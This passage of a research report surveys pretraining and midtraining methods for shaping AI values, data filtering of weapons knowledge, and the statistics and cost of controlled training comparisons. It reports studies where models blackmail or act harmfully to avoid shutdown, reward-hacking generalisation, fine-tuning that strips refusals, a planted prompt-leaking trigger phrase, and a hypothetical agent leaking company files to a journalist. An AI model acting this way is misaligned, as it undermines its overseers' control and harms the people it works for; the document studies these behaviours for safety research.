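*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a refinement. Because developers mix the documents with ordinary text, the difference in brackets also includes whatever the model learned from that text. To remove this part, a developer trains a second copy of the base model for the same number of tokens on ordinary text alone and subtracts its parameters instead:

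θ(new) = θ(finished) + [θ(documents) − θ(ordinary text)]

If grafting worked reliably, it would save most of the compute needed to repeat later stages. In the earlier example with lengthy reinforcement learning, a change in continued pretraining took just over 20,000 H100-hours, almost all of it for post-training. The simple graft would take about 36 hours, and the refined one about 72, plus testing. A developer could also reuse the copy trained on ordinary text for the next revision.

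The evidence from Baines and colleagues is mixed. After ambiguous fine-tuning, a model with a graft from the charter documents followed the charter in 40% of conflicts, compared with 20% for a model with a graft from unrelated text. This difference was smaller than those in the larger models that had ordinary midtraining. A model with a graft meant to teach the invented programming language solved no test problems until it had some supervised examples. Grafting also doesn't determine whether the model follows the documents or its post-training when the two conflict, since the finished model keeps everything it learned in post-training.

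### When the effect is likely to last

Documents may mainly influence behaviour that later training leaves open, which would explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. The later conversations in Li and colleagues' experiment were consistent with the documents, as were the rewards in Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the examples contradicted the documents, and the model followed the examples.

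Rewards can do the same. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a 20-billion-parameter model a constitution with documents, conversations and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. By the end, it answered such requests about as often as a model that had never learned the constitution, though some effects of its other training persisted in situations the new rewards didn't cover.

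Documents can't easily change how a model generalises from its own bad behaviour either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, as compatible with good character. This was meant to stop a model that learned to cheat from becoming worse in other ways, but it failed. O'Brien and colleagues had some success with documents describing a special mode in which bad behaviour is allowed, which they then mentioned in the instructions during harmful fine-tuning. A 120-billion-parameter model behaved better outside the mode as a result, but the method did not work reliably at other sizes. An ordinary instruction permitting bad behaviour during fine-tuning worked at least as well, without any midtraining.

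The effect of later training that neither supports nor contradicts the documents is harder to predict. Kutasov and colleagues' documents greatly reduced blackmail when followed only by training on general chats, and Zhao and colleagues' models stayed safe through general reinforcement learning. In Korbak and colleagues' experiment at OpenAI, the effect faded. The length of the reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since Korbak and colleagues imitated a commercial process, whereas Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 prompts. Nobody has yet varied the length while keeping the documents and tests the same.

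The documents also differed, since those used at OpenAI told stories about various AI systems, while Li and colleagues' and Anthropic's mostly explained the principles that a particular assistant should follow. A model may not apply a story about another AI to itself. Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence for this in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved much more often in one test when given a different name. But their stories about other AI systems also reduced misbehaviour, so this can't be the whole explanation.

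The choice of tests may matter as much. Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues obtained their most striking results in scenarios where an AI faces replacement or shutdown and can prevent it by doing something harmful. OpenAI included a similar blackmail scenario, one of the few tests in which documents about good behaviour clearly did better than documents about bad behaviour. The three groups may therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Documents seem to help in dramatic situations that resemble familiar stories about AI, but there is much less evidence that they help with everyday deception or cheating on programming tasks.

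Contradictory examples are probably the most practical concern for a developer revising a specification. When OpenAI placed its highest rules above system messages in September 2025, most existing training conversations would have remained correct, because the two rarely conflict. The few that showed which should prevail would have followed the old order. If OpenAI had midtrained a model on documents about the new order but left those few conversations in its post-training data, Baines and colleagues' results suggest that the model might well have learned to explain the new order while still following the old one.

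## Fixing general values early and specific rules later

Much of a behavioural specification hardly ever changes. A developer could put this lasting part into pretraining and leave the rest to post-training, where small changes are cheap. On this reply to the argument from cost, pretraining is still expensive to repeat, but a developer would not need to repeat it often.

### What lasts and what changes

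At OpenAI's pace in 2026, about nine months pass between the start of one pretraining run and the arrival of the base model after it. OpenAI revises the Model Spec about twice in that time. If each revision changed one rule in twenty, chosen at random, about 90% of the rules (0.95²) would be the same after two revisions. Real revisions have clustered in a few subjects, such as new products and teenage users, so if a developer kept those subjects out of the pretraining documents, more than 90% of the rules in those documents should be unchanged.

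Honesty, acceptance of human oversight and the absence of certain dangerous knowledge are good candidates for early training, while product rules, tone and borderline topics are better left until later. The constitution that Minder and colleagues wrote for their pretraining reflections follows a similar division. Its article on serious wrongdoing covers murder, torture and slavery, which international law prohibits without exception, and crimes such as fraud and trafficking, which are illegal in most democracies. It leaves out drug use, sex work and civil disobedience because their legal status varies. The writer of each reflection is also instructed to point out conflicts between values, such as free speech and the prevention of harm, without settling them. A later change of policy on cannabis would therefore leave most of the reflections usable.

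Some subjects, such as tone, are harder to assign to either pretraining or post-training. Developers adjust tone often, but an assistant that sounds warmer because it praises a bad business plan is being dishonest. Early documents could teach the assistant not to praise work it considers poor, and post-training could determine how gently it criticises.

Accepting correction seems as lasting as any value, but a model also has to know whose correction to accept, and that can change. OpenAI, for example, changed its order of authority in September 2025. Early documents could therefore describe an AI that lets the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down, without specifying who those people are. Minder and colleagues' constitution has articles on accountability and the concentration of power, but none on an AI accepting correction. This may be why their early reflections didn't make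 models more willing to accept correction.

Whistleblowing is a harder case. The constitution lists it among the things that support accountability, which is uncontroversial for human employees. An AI agent with access to a company's email might act on the same principle, misunderstand what it reads, and send files to a journalist. The value of not hiding misconduct will probably last, but the rules on what an agent may do about misconduct will probably change as agents gain more access. Each of these subjects involves both general values and specific rules, so whoever writes the documents has to separate the two sentence by sentence.

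### Attaching the assistant to a character

Minder and colleagues use the word persona for the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's texts. Identifying the speaker helps a model predict the next word, so pretraining plausibly teaches it to imitate many personas. On this view, post-training assembles the assistant from personas the model has already learned. Minder and colleagues wanted the assistant to be a specific persona they had written, so in post-training they began each of the assistant's answers with the marker that had preceded each reflection in pretraining. They call the link between the assistant and the pretrained character persona binding, and ran several experiments to find out what it depends on.

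One experiment tested whether the assistant could use information that appeared only in its pretraining data. The reflections and the fine-tuning answers both cite articles of the constitution by number. For each of five articles, the researchers removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited it, trained on the rest, and then asked questions that called for that article. The model with early reflections still cited the missing articles at 21% of its normal rate on average, while the ordinary model never cited them.

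The zero is unsurprising, because the ordinary model had never seen those article numbers. The 21% shows that some content can pass from pretraining to the assistant without any demonstration. But about four fifths of the citations disappeared, and a model can cite an article without following it. GLM-4.5-Air still endorsed its charter after contrary examples had taught it to choose the cheapest crew.

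A second experiment compared two sets of fine-tuning answers to the same prompts. One set was the original answers from public datasets. The model that had written the reflections produced the other set, with the constitution in its instructions. The early reflections gave a clear advantage in moral dilemmas only when fine-tuning used that model's answers. Using the pretraining marker in the chat format made little difference, so the content and voice of the answers seem to matter more than the marker in front of them.

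The researchers also varied the share of fine-tuning conversations about harmful requests from 0% to 60%, keeping the total at 300,000. Scores on the constitution test and the dilemmas barely changed, and the models with early reflections kept their lead at every share. Adding the first conversations about harmful requests sharply increased resistance to jailbreaks, but raising their share above 5% improved it only modestly.

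Minder and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining determines the values goes a little too far, because even with no safety examples, the answers to ordinary requests followed the constitution. The experiment varied the number of harmful requests but not the amount of text in the character's voice. Together with the second experiment, it suggests that the values depend on both early reflections and matching answers, but require few examples about harm.

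This still helps a developer who expects to revise its rules on refusals, since post-training largely controls those. Computing time is another reason to fix general values early and specific rules later. Writing the reflections took about 13,000 hours on Nvidia's GH200 chips, and pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model took 6,300. Writing the fine-tuning answers took about 160 hours, and one pass of fine-tuning would take about two more at the speed of pretraining. Changing a general value from the start of pretraining would therefore take about 120 times as much computing time as changing the answers.

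The cost of writing reflections depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model that later trains on it. If a model with 100 times as many parameters trained on the same text, writing the reflections would add only about 2% to the cost of pretraining.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing text from the pretraining data can produce a lasting effect that doesn't depend on a specification or a character. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology relevant to weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from some 24,000 documents on the subject, then flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. Their strictest filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder version, used only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, passed the flagged documents to a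 small classifier and kept the ones it classified as harmless.

The classifier used less than 1% as many operations as training the model. The whole filtering process took 80 H100 chips a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, but a developer can reuse the filtered data for later models.

The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored at about chance when they evaluated each possible answer without access to the others. Their general abilities did not measurably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles soon undid those safeguards, but it didn't affect the filtered models.

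A developer can revise its rules on biology questions without disturbing this kind of ignorance. Removing too much text is also easier to correct than removing too little, because the developer can train the model further on what was missing. As another remedy, O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of sensitive material only when it is working for trusted users. If a filter removes too little, developers have no comparably reliable way to take the knowledge out afterwards.

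The database works because filtered models can still use information supplied in their context, but this is also the method's main weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. An agent that can search the web may therefore find the information that filtering removed from its training data.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for values. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, whereas tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge and can emerge without those documents. This would explain why deleting harmful web pages made Maini and colleagues' model comply with more harmful requests. Deleting lies from the training data is likewise not enough to make a model honest.

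Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities, and it was more effective in larger models. Their largest filtered models were only as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. They could still align the filtered models on medical questions, so a model doesn't seem to need detailed knowledge of a subject to learn how to behave when someone asks about it.

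### What developers have adopted

OpenAI has used this kind of filter in at least two models. For its open-weights model, it reused GPT-4o's pretraining filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, according to company documentation quoted by Fortune (2025). Filtering is more valuable for open-weights models because anyone can download them and train away their refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had disclosed exactly what they removed, how much, or how they measured the effect.

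Anthropic's published results were weaker than those O'Brien and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance*. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models pretrained with and without a filter for weapons-related text. The filter lowered accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. It caused no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. The two papers' results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to remove, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose to filter out too much text rather than too little.

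Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company decided not to rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only very specific information had little effect, and removing enough to matter would probably have made the models much less useful for science. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers, which its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes as safeguards that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. One of Wei's reasons was that classifiers are easy to update against new jailbreaks, which is the iteration-cost argument applied to knowledge, where the case for early intervention is unusually strong.

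Classifiers protect a model only while they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. If information about bioweapons had been left out of the pretraining data, it would have remained absent throughout the lapse.

Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument", because it gives a model one fixed set of capabilities. Its researchers have shown that they can confine knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses to a removable subset of a model's parameters. If this works in large commercial models, a developer could pretrain once, offer versions with and without the knowledge, and decide after pretraining who gets which version.

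### Where the division could fail

The general values fixed early and the specific rules added later are less independent than the reply implies. A developer that buys conversations from contractors, or reuses a dataset from an older model, could end up with answers that don't match the pretrained character, and so lose the benefit of the early training. Rewriting the answers to match is fairly cheap, and in Minder and colleagues' experiments it changed general ability scores by at most 1.6 points. But each conversation in those experiments was a single question and answer. Keeping a character consistent through hours of work by a software agent may be much harder, and every revision of the specific rules would have to preserve that consistency.

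Anthropic replaced its whole constitution in January 2026, which suggests that the general values may need revision too. A model may also learn priorities that differ from the ones its developer intended. Minder and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 which of 16 values their constitution clearly favours and which it clearly doesn't, then compared its answers with each model's choices in the dilemmas. Even the two models with early reflections ordered only 75% and 65% of the relevant pairs as the constitution implies, while the others ordered 28% to 32% that way. Chance would give 50%, and with only 16 values, no single model's result differed significantly from chance.

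If a developer disliked the result, adding more reflections late might not help, since late reflections had barely changed the ordinary model's priorities. Demonstrations might work better, since a few contrary examples overturned the trading charter. But if early values are that easy to correct, a few careless demonstrations could probably damage them too. A developer also needs to be more confident that a value is right when early training makes it more durable.

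The largest gap in the evidence concerns reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues list whether persona binding survives this stage as an open problem. Their post-training was one pass of fine-tuning, which took perhaps two chip-hours of computation. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run for an open model that used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips over four weeks, up to 7 million chip-hours, and generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks. None of Minder and colleagues' tests put nearly that much pressure on a model's behaviour.

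The closest evidence comes from Minder and colleagues' further training on chemistry. Training on 60,000 chemistry examples alone raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2% and restored most of the lost performance on values. Mixing similar examples into reinforcement learning might preserve the binding, unless the training rewards conduct that the character would reject. The researchers have released their models, so others could test this without another pretraining run. However, a 3-billion-parameter model may be too weak for the long agent tasks that commercial developers now use in training.

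## Why controlled comparisons of full training runs are scarce

The third premise is that few controlled comparisons show which changes early in training work. Several research groups have now published some, but the largest models of known size that they pretrained had 6.9 billion parameters, and they usually trained each version only once. To get equally direct evidence about a large commercial model, a developer would have to repeat its full training run. Researchers therefore use cheaper substitutes, which rest on extra assumptions.

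### The effect of a training change

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a training change as a difference between two averages. Let ψ be the training recipe, which includes the architecture, the data and every setting the developer controls. Let a be the change, such as adding documents about honest AI systems, and y the outcome, such as the share of misaligned choices in a test. The effect is

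τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y with a | ψ] − E[y without a | ψ]

E is the expected value, the average over many runs that differ only by chance. If a model made misaligned choices 35% of the time on average without the documents and 15% with them, the effect would be −20 percentage points.

An effect measured with one training recipe may differ under another. For example, the documents that Tice and colleagues used had a smaller effect once the recipe included post-training.

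König and colleagues borrow four kinds of validity from the social sciences to describe how an estimate of this effect can go wrong:

- Statistical validity means that the estimate is not mostly chance. It is doubtful when researchers have trained each version once.
- Internal validity means that the change caused the difference. It fails if the model with the extra documents also had better post-training.
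- External validity means that the effect also occurs under the recipe the developer cares about. An effect in a model with 3 billion parameters may disappear in one a hundred times larger.
- Construct validity means that the experiment tests the change and the outcome in the original question. A multiple-choice test about shutdown may be a poor measure of what an agent does with real tools.

### Three substitutes for the ideal experiment

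The ideal experiment would train the full-size model many times with the change and many times without it. Researchers most often substitute a proxy, a version of the model, the change or the outcome that takes fewer resources to study. They can train a small model on the same recipe repeatedly until the estimate is reliable, but they need at least some larger runs to find out whether it holds at full size. Using a proxy for the change or the outcome threatens construct validity. For example, testing base models is a proxy for testing finished assistants, and in the experiments on late documents it gave the wrong impression of which starting point was best.

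Researchers can also compare existing models. This observational approach requires no training and covers models that no university could afford to reproduce, but it makes causes hard to identify. König and colleagues give the example of newer models, which need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures might explain this, but developers have also increasingly tuned their training data to resemble benchmark tasks. In alignment, a company that writes careful documents for pretraining probably takes more care over post-training too, so if its models were compared with other companies', some of the documents' apparent benefit would come from post-training. Few models have fully documented training, and combining model families to enlarge the sample averages over effects that may differ between them.

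The remaining substitute is to fit many experiments into a single run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens while running ten experiments at once. For example, one taught the model facts about fictional entities, and another planted a trigger phrase that made it leak its prompt. Together the experiments altered 1.8% of the tokens. Five of them repeated earlier studies and reproduced the main findings. The researchers also continued training from existing checkpoints to test whether the experiments affected one another, and found the interactions negligible.

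This method requires that no experiment affect another's results. König and colleagues call a violation interference, and consider it a central threat because everything a model learns changes the same parameters. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured a substantial case in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents, randomly picking one from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared this run with the institute's published run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the replaced tokens.

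When a scientific paper appeared once in the training data, the average log-probability of its tokens rose by 0.023 more than that of a matched paper left out of the data. The excluded papers also gained 0.042, apparently because the model had read so many similar ones. Without the matched papers, the researchers would have attributed most of this shared gain to reading the paper itself.

Interference is a bigger problem for research on values, because developers want values to spread to situations that the documents don't cover. If one run contained documents about two constitutions, each would probably affect the test of the other. Single-run experiments are better suited to narrow questions, such as how many times a model must be trained on a rule before it can recall it. Bordt and Pawelczyk studied a similar question with an algorithm that checked the model's knowledge of their fictional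 facts every 1,000 training steps and adjusted how often the facts appeared.

### Midtraining as a stand-in for pretraining

König and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can mislead researchers about what the same data would do in pretraining. They give the example of privacy researchers, who often test whether a model leaks private text by fine-tuning it on that text for several passes. In pretraining, a model typically trains on a text only once and soon forgets much of what it learned early. Fine-tuning therefore tends to overestimate leakage, and a developer who relied on it might sacrifice performance for protection the model didn't need.

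Midtraining is a closer substitute, since the model still learns by predicting ordinary documents. However, the documents arrive when the model already has most of its knowledge, and relatively little text prediction follows them. The learning rate is usually also falling. Banaei and colleagues' results show how much these conditions matter for the memory of individual documents. They tested their model at checkpoints throughout its 23,852 steps of midtraining and obtained these averages:

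| When the document appeared | Gain in log-probability at the next checkpoint | Share of the gain left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% |
| After step 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% |

The early documents had a larger effect at first because the learning rate was higher, but the model then had more time to forget them. Both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018. A researcher who tested only the finished model would have concluded that the model forgot nothing and that timing made no difference. Banaei and colleagues point out that the two tendencies nearly cancelled because of this particular learning-rate schedule. Pretraining has a different schedule and far more text, so researchers can't easily predict the effect of documents in pretraining from their effect in midtraining. Models may also retain values differently from the wording of individual documents.

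The alignment experiments suggest that midtraining results can be a misleading guide to what the same data would do in pretraining. A team that tested Minder and colleagues' reflections late in training, to decide whether to include them in pretraining, would have dropped them and missed the benefit of including them early. A team that ran a short test of Tice and colleagues' documents about badly behaved AI at the end of training would have misjudged even the direction of their effect, unless the difference between the single runs was due to chance.

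These objections don't apply to midtraining experiments when the developer intends to add the documents during midtraining. OpenAI's finding that such documents had little benefit in realistic tests is direct evidence about midtraining but only indirect evidence about pretraining.

### A budget for testing the starting point

A 2026 proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects, sets out the cost of a direct test of timing. The researchers want to know whether methods normally used in post-training, such as supervised fine-tuning and preference training, work better when applied partway through pretraining. In the main experiment, they would pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and save checkpoints after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of them. They would apply each of four methods to each checkpoint, then resume ordinary pretraining on the remaining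 tokens.

A branch that starts at 20% still has 80% of the run to complete, one that starts at 40% has 60%, and so on. For each method and seed, the four branches that start before the end cost

0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2 full runs

Training four models from scratch would take twice as much compute. Even without this, testing four methods with two seeds requires the equivalent of 16 full runs. The proposal allows about 10,000 GPU-hours per run on Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The table shows the budget for the whole experiment.

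| Item | H200-hours |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary pretraining runs | 20,000 |
| The interventions themselves | 1,600 |
| Resumed pretraining after the interventions | 160,000 |
| Post-training and a final round of alignment training | 10,210 |
| Tests | 2,950 |

With 15% added for failed runs and tuning, the budget is about 224,000 hours, or $672,000 at the proposed price of $3 an hour, though the real cost could differ. Minder and colleagues needed only 6,300 hours on comparable chips to pretrain a model of the same size on the same number of tokens.

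Resuming pretraining would take a hundred times as long as the interventions. A branch at 100% avoids this because no pretraining remains, which probably helps to explain why researchers have published so much more about changes made after pretraining than during it. The budget also allows for fewer repeats of pretraining, with two seeds compared with four for each intervention and for most of the post-training. The proposal includes an option to use only one pretraining seed, which would roughly halve the cost.

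Using the same design for a large commercial model would cost between $2 billion and $4 billion, based on 16 runs of 10²⁶ operations at the earlier estimate of $130 million to $260 million each. A developer could run a much smaller experiment by branching once from a run it was carrying out anyway. If the branch started 80% of the way through and the main run served as the control, the extra pretraining would cost $26 million to $52 million. The largest companies could afford that, but the experiment would test only one late starting point, with one run of each version.

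### What one seed hides

Suppose that repeated runs of the same recipe give test scores with a standard deviation of s. If a researcher trains one model with a change and one without it, and chance affects the two runs independently, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

√(s² + s²) ≈ 1.4 s

If s were 2 percentage points, a value assumed for illustration, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and a difference would have to exceed about 5.5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Tice and colleagues' 22-point reduction after post-training would be well above that threshold, but the two-point gap between their early and late documents would be below it.

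More runs reduce the error, but small differences require a great many. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

runs of each version. With s at 2 points, confirming a two-point difference takes about 16 runs of each, or 32 in all. At the 20,000 H100-hours each that Tice and colleagues' runs took, this would cost $1 million to $2 million. A ten-point difference would usually show up with a single run of each version, provided the researcher already knew s. Two single runs give no information about s, so it has to come from somewhere else.

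Two versions that branch from the same checkpoint should differ less by chance, because they share their initial parameters and early data. Tice and colleagues' late versions had this advantage, which the version trained on documents throughout lacked. But comparing versions from one checkpoint doesn't show whether the documents would have had the same effect in another pretraining run.

Tice and colleagues, like Baines and colleagues in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, could not afford more seeds, and the error bars in their papers can be misleading. The error bars on Tice and colleagues' main results reflect eight ways of presenting the questions to the same model. Those in Baines and colleagues' experiment with an invented programming language come from tests of a single midtraining run. Neither set includes the variation between training runs with different seeds. *Thinking in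 a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured both this variation and the error from testing by repeating a fine-tuning run with different seeds. Scores varied about twice as much between runs as the usual error bar for a 1,000-question test would suggest.

### How much runs vary

Tice and colleagues defend their single runs by citing evidence that training is surprisingly stable. Part of that evidence is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Average accuracy was largely consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size and both with sudden jumps in loss during training.

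However, the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, and models with similar averages often answered individual questions differently. Their agreement was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the same is true of alignment, two runs could have equal rates of misaligned choices but misbehave in different situations. A developer that had examined one closely would know less about the other than it might expect from their matching scores.

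Newer measurements on larger models also show stable averages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports 72 training runs of models with 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters. The runs tested whether replacing half of the web text with rewritten text improved performance, and each version was trained with nine combinations of initial parameters and data order. The average score across 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points, while the rewritten text raised it by about 5 points. A single run of each version would almost certainly have been enough to detect a gain of that size.

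Individual benchmarks are less dependable than average scores. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that for a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, chance alone can change accuracy by 2% to 4%. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3-billion-parameter models were trained on artificial sequences before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the method raised the average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so someone with only one seed could have reported either that it harmed grammar or that it helped.

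An average over unrelated benchmarks is steadier because some of the chance errors cancel. Averaging may help less with alignment tests, which often contain many questions on the same theme. For example, a model that happens to learn a slightly different attitude to shutdown could shift on every question about it. The measurements above all concern capability, so they don't provide a value of s for misaligned choices. The Manifund experiment would provide one, at least for small models.

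Researchers can get a rough idea of the noise from the checkpoints of a single run. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, varying the initial parameters in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated most between the last checkpoints of a single run also tended to vary most between runs with different seeds (R² of 0.82 for initial parameters and 0.86 for data order). Tice and colleagues report results from checkpoints throughout midtraining, so readers can make a similar check on their base models. But this check cannot show whether the whole run was unusual, and it leaves out the randomness of post-training.

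Repeating midtraining costs much less than repeating the full training run. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* took about 56 days to produce on 1,024 H100s, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Midtraining took a day and a half of that time, with two runs in parallel, each on half of the chips. One such run therefore cost at most about $37,000, or 1.3% of the total. Post-training each extra version would add to this, but a developer of that size could reasonably afford to test a midtraining change with several seeds.

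Open models can also save researchers from having to train a control. Banaei and colleagues trained only the altered version of OLMo 2 and downloaded the original. Tice and colleagues took the pretrained checkpoint for their baseline from *Deep Ignorance*, an earlier project on filtering biology data. With one seed, using a published control halves the training needed for a comparison. The control has to come with its training data, though, and König and colleagues note that developers commonly don't release the pretraining mixture even when they release a model's parameters.

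## How well small models predict what data does to large ones

Capabilities teams already use small proxy models to choose pretraining data, and a safety team would probably do the same. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from ordinary web text, mathematics and code. There, small models predict how data will affect large ones surprisingly well, but only for some kinds of question.

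### Choosing a data mix

In the simplest version, a team trains a small model on each candidate data mix, ranks the mixes by the small models' scores, and trains the full-size model on the top-ranked mix.

When the candidates are mixes of many data sources, there are too many to try them all. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe how the Allen Institute for AI handled this for Olmo 3. They trained small models on a random sample of mixes, fit a formula that predicts the score from the proportions, and used it to find the mix with the best predicted score. The number of small models needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. They settled on 3(m + 1) models for m sources, which is 75 for web text divided into 24 topics.

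These models have 30 million parameters each. Training all 75 on 100 tokens per parameter would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 7% of what it takes to train a single 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Using much smaller models is risky. Models with at least 15 million parameters ranked the mixes with a rank correlation of about 0.89 or more to the rankings from 1-billion-parameter models, but the correlation was only 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters.

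Developers also add and revise sources while they prepare a run. Chen and colleagues found that developers could keep the relative proportions of the unaffected sources and recalculate the rest. Over five updates, this method used 74% fewer small models than starting again each time and kept 95% of the benefit. A safety team that expects to rewrite its documents several times could use the same method to train fewer small models.

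### What a rank correlation leaves out

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks, and there are n items with no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a team tests five data mixes on small models, and someone later trains a large model on each. Rank correlation measures how closely the small-model and large-model rankings of the mixes agree. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and opposite ones give −1.

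| Mix | Rank in large models | Rank in small models | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Despite this seemingly high correlation, the team would have chosen B when A was better. Another measure, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs that the small models put in the right order. Here it is 8 out of 10, or 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

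Choosing the wrong dataset based on a small model's results may barely lower the large model's score. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranks seven fine-tuning datasets on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.82, and the top two datasets swap places. Those two scored 51.92 and 51.90 on the larger model, so choosing the small model's top dataset would have lowered the score by 0.02 points. The dataset that ranked third on the small model was a worse choice, since it ranked fifth on the large one and scored 2.7 points below the best. A team that can do two or three large runs can guard against such mistakes by testing the top few candidates at a larger size.

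### Testing the method against large models

To find out how often small models lead to the right choice of data, researchers also have to train larger models on the data that did worse in the small ones. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 versions of pretraining data that differed in their sources, filtering and deduplication. They used three seeds for each combination of size and data. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100-hours, as much compute as 41 of Tice and colleagues' runs.

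Magnusson and colleagues ranked datasets using 150-million-parameter models, and the ranking matched the order at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of dataset pairs. Each small run needed only about 2% of the compute of a large one. They also tried eight kinds of scaling law, which fit a curve to results at several sizes and extrapolate it. Such a curve can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot, but none of the eight gave better decisions than the ranking for the same compute.

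Chance accounts for some of the errors. For some of the datasets, scores on most benchmarks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, even at 1 billion parameters.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, compared losses instead of benchmark scores. They trained models on ten different bodies of text and measured the loss of each on six test sets. The training texts ranked in nearly the same order by loss for models with 57 million parameters as for models with 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute. The smallest models had 19 times fewer parameters than the large ones and used 370 times less compute. Their losses still correlated highly with those of the large models on four test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering.

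If a 175-fold compute gap were also safe for a commercial run of 10²⁶ operations, each small run would need 5.7 × 10²³ operations, as many as 25 of Tice and colleagues' runs combined. At the prices used earlier, each candidate would cost about $0.7 million to $1.5 million, or 0.6% of the cost of the full run. But nobody has shown that the same ratio applies at that size, and the largest models in both experiments were far smaller than commercial ones.

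### Rankings that depend on the learning rate

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that datasets should be compared by how well a large model performs after its training settings are tuned to each one. In a company, one team typically chooses the data and another then tunes the settings to suit it. Researchers usually train all their small models with the same settings to make the comparison fair, but the data that does best under those settings may not be the data that gives the best large model after tuning.

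Researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on a well-known web dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original gave better results at one common learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates gave better results at a slightly higher rate. A team could have recommended either dataset, depending on which learning rate it used.

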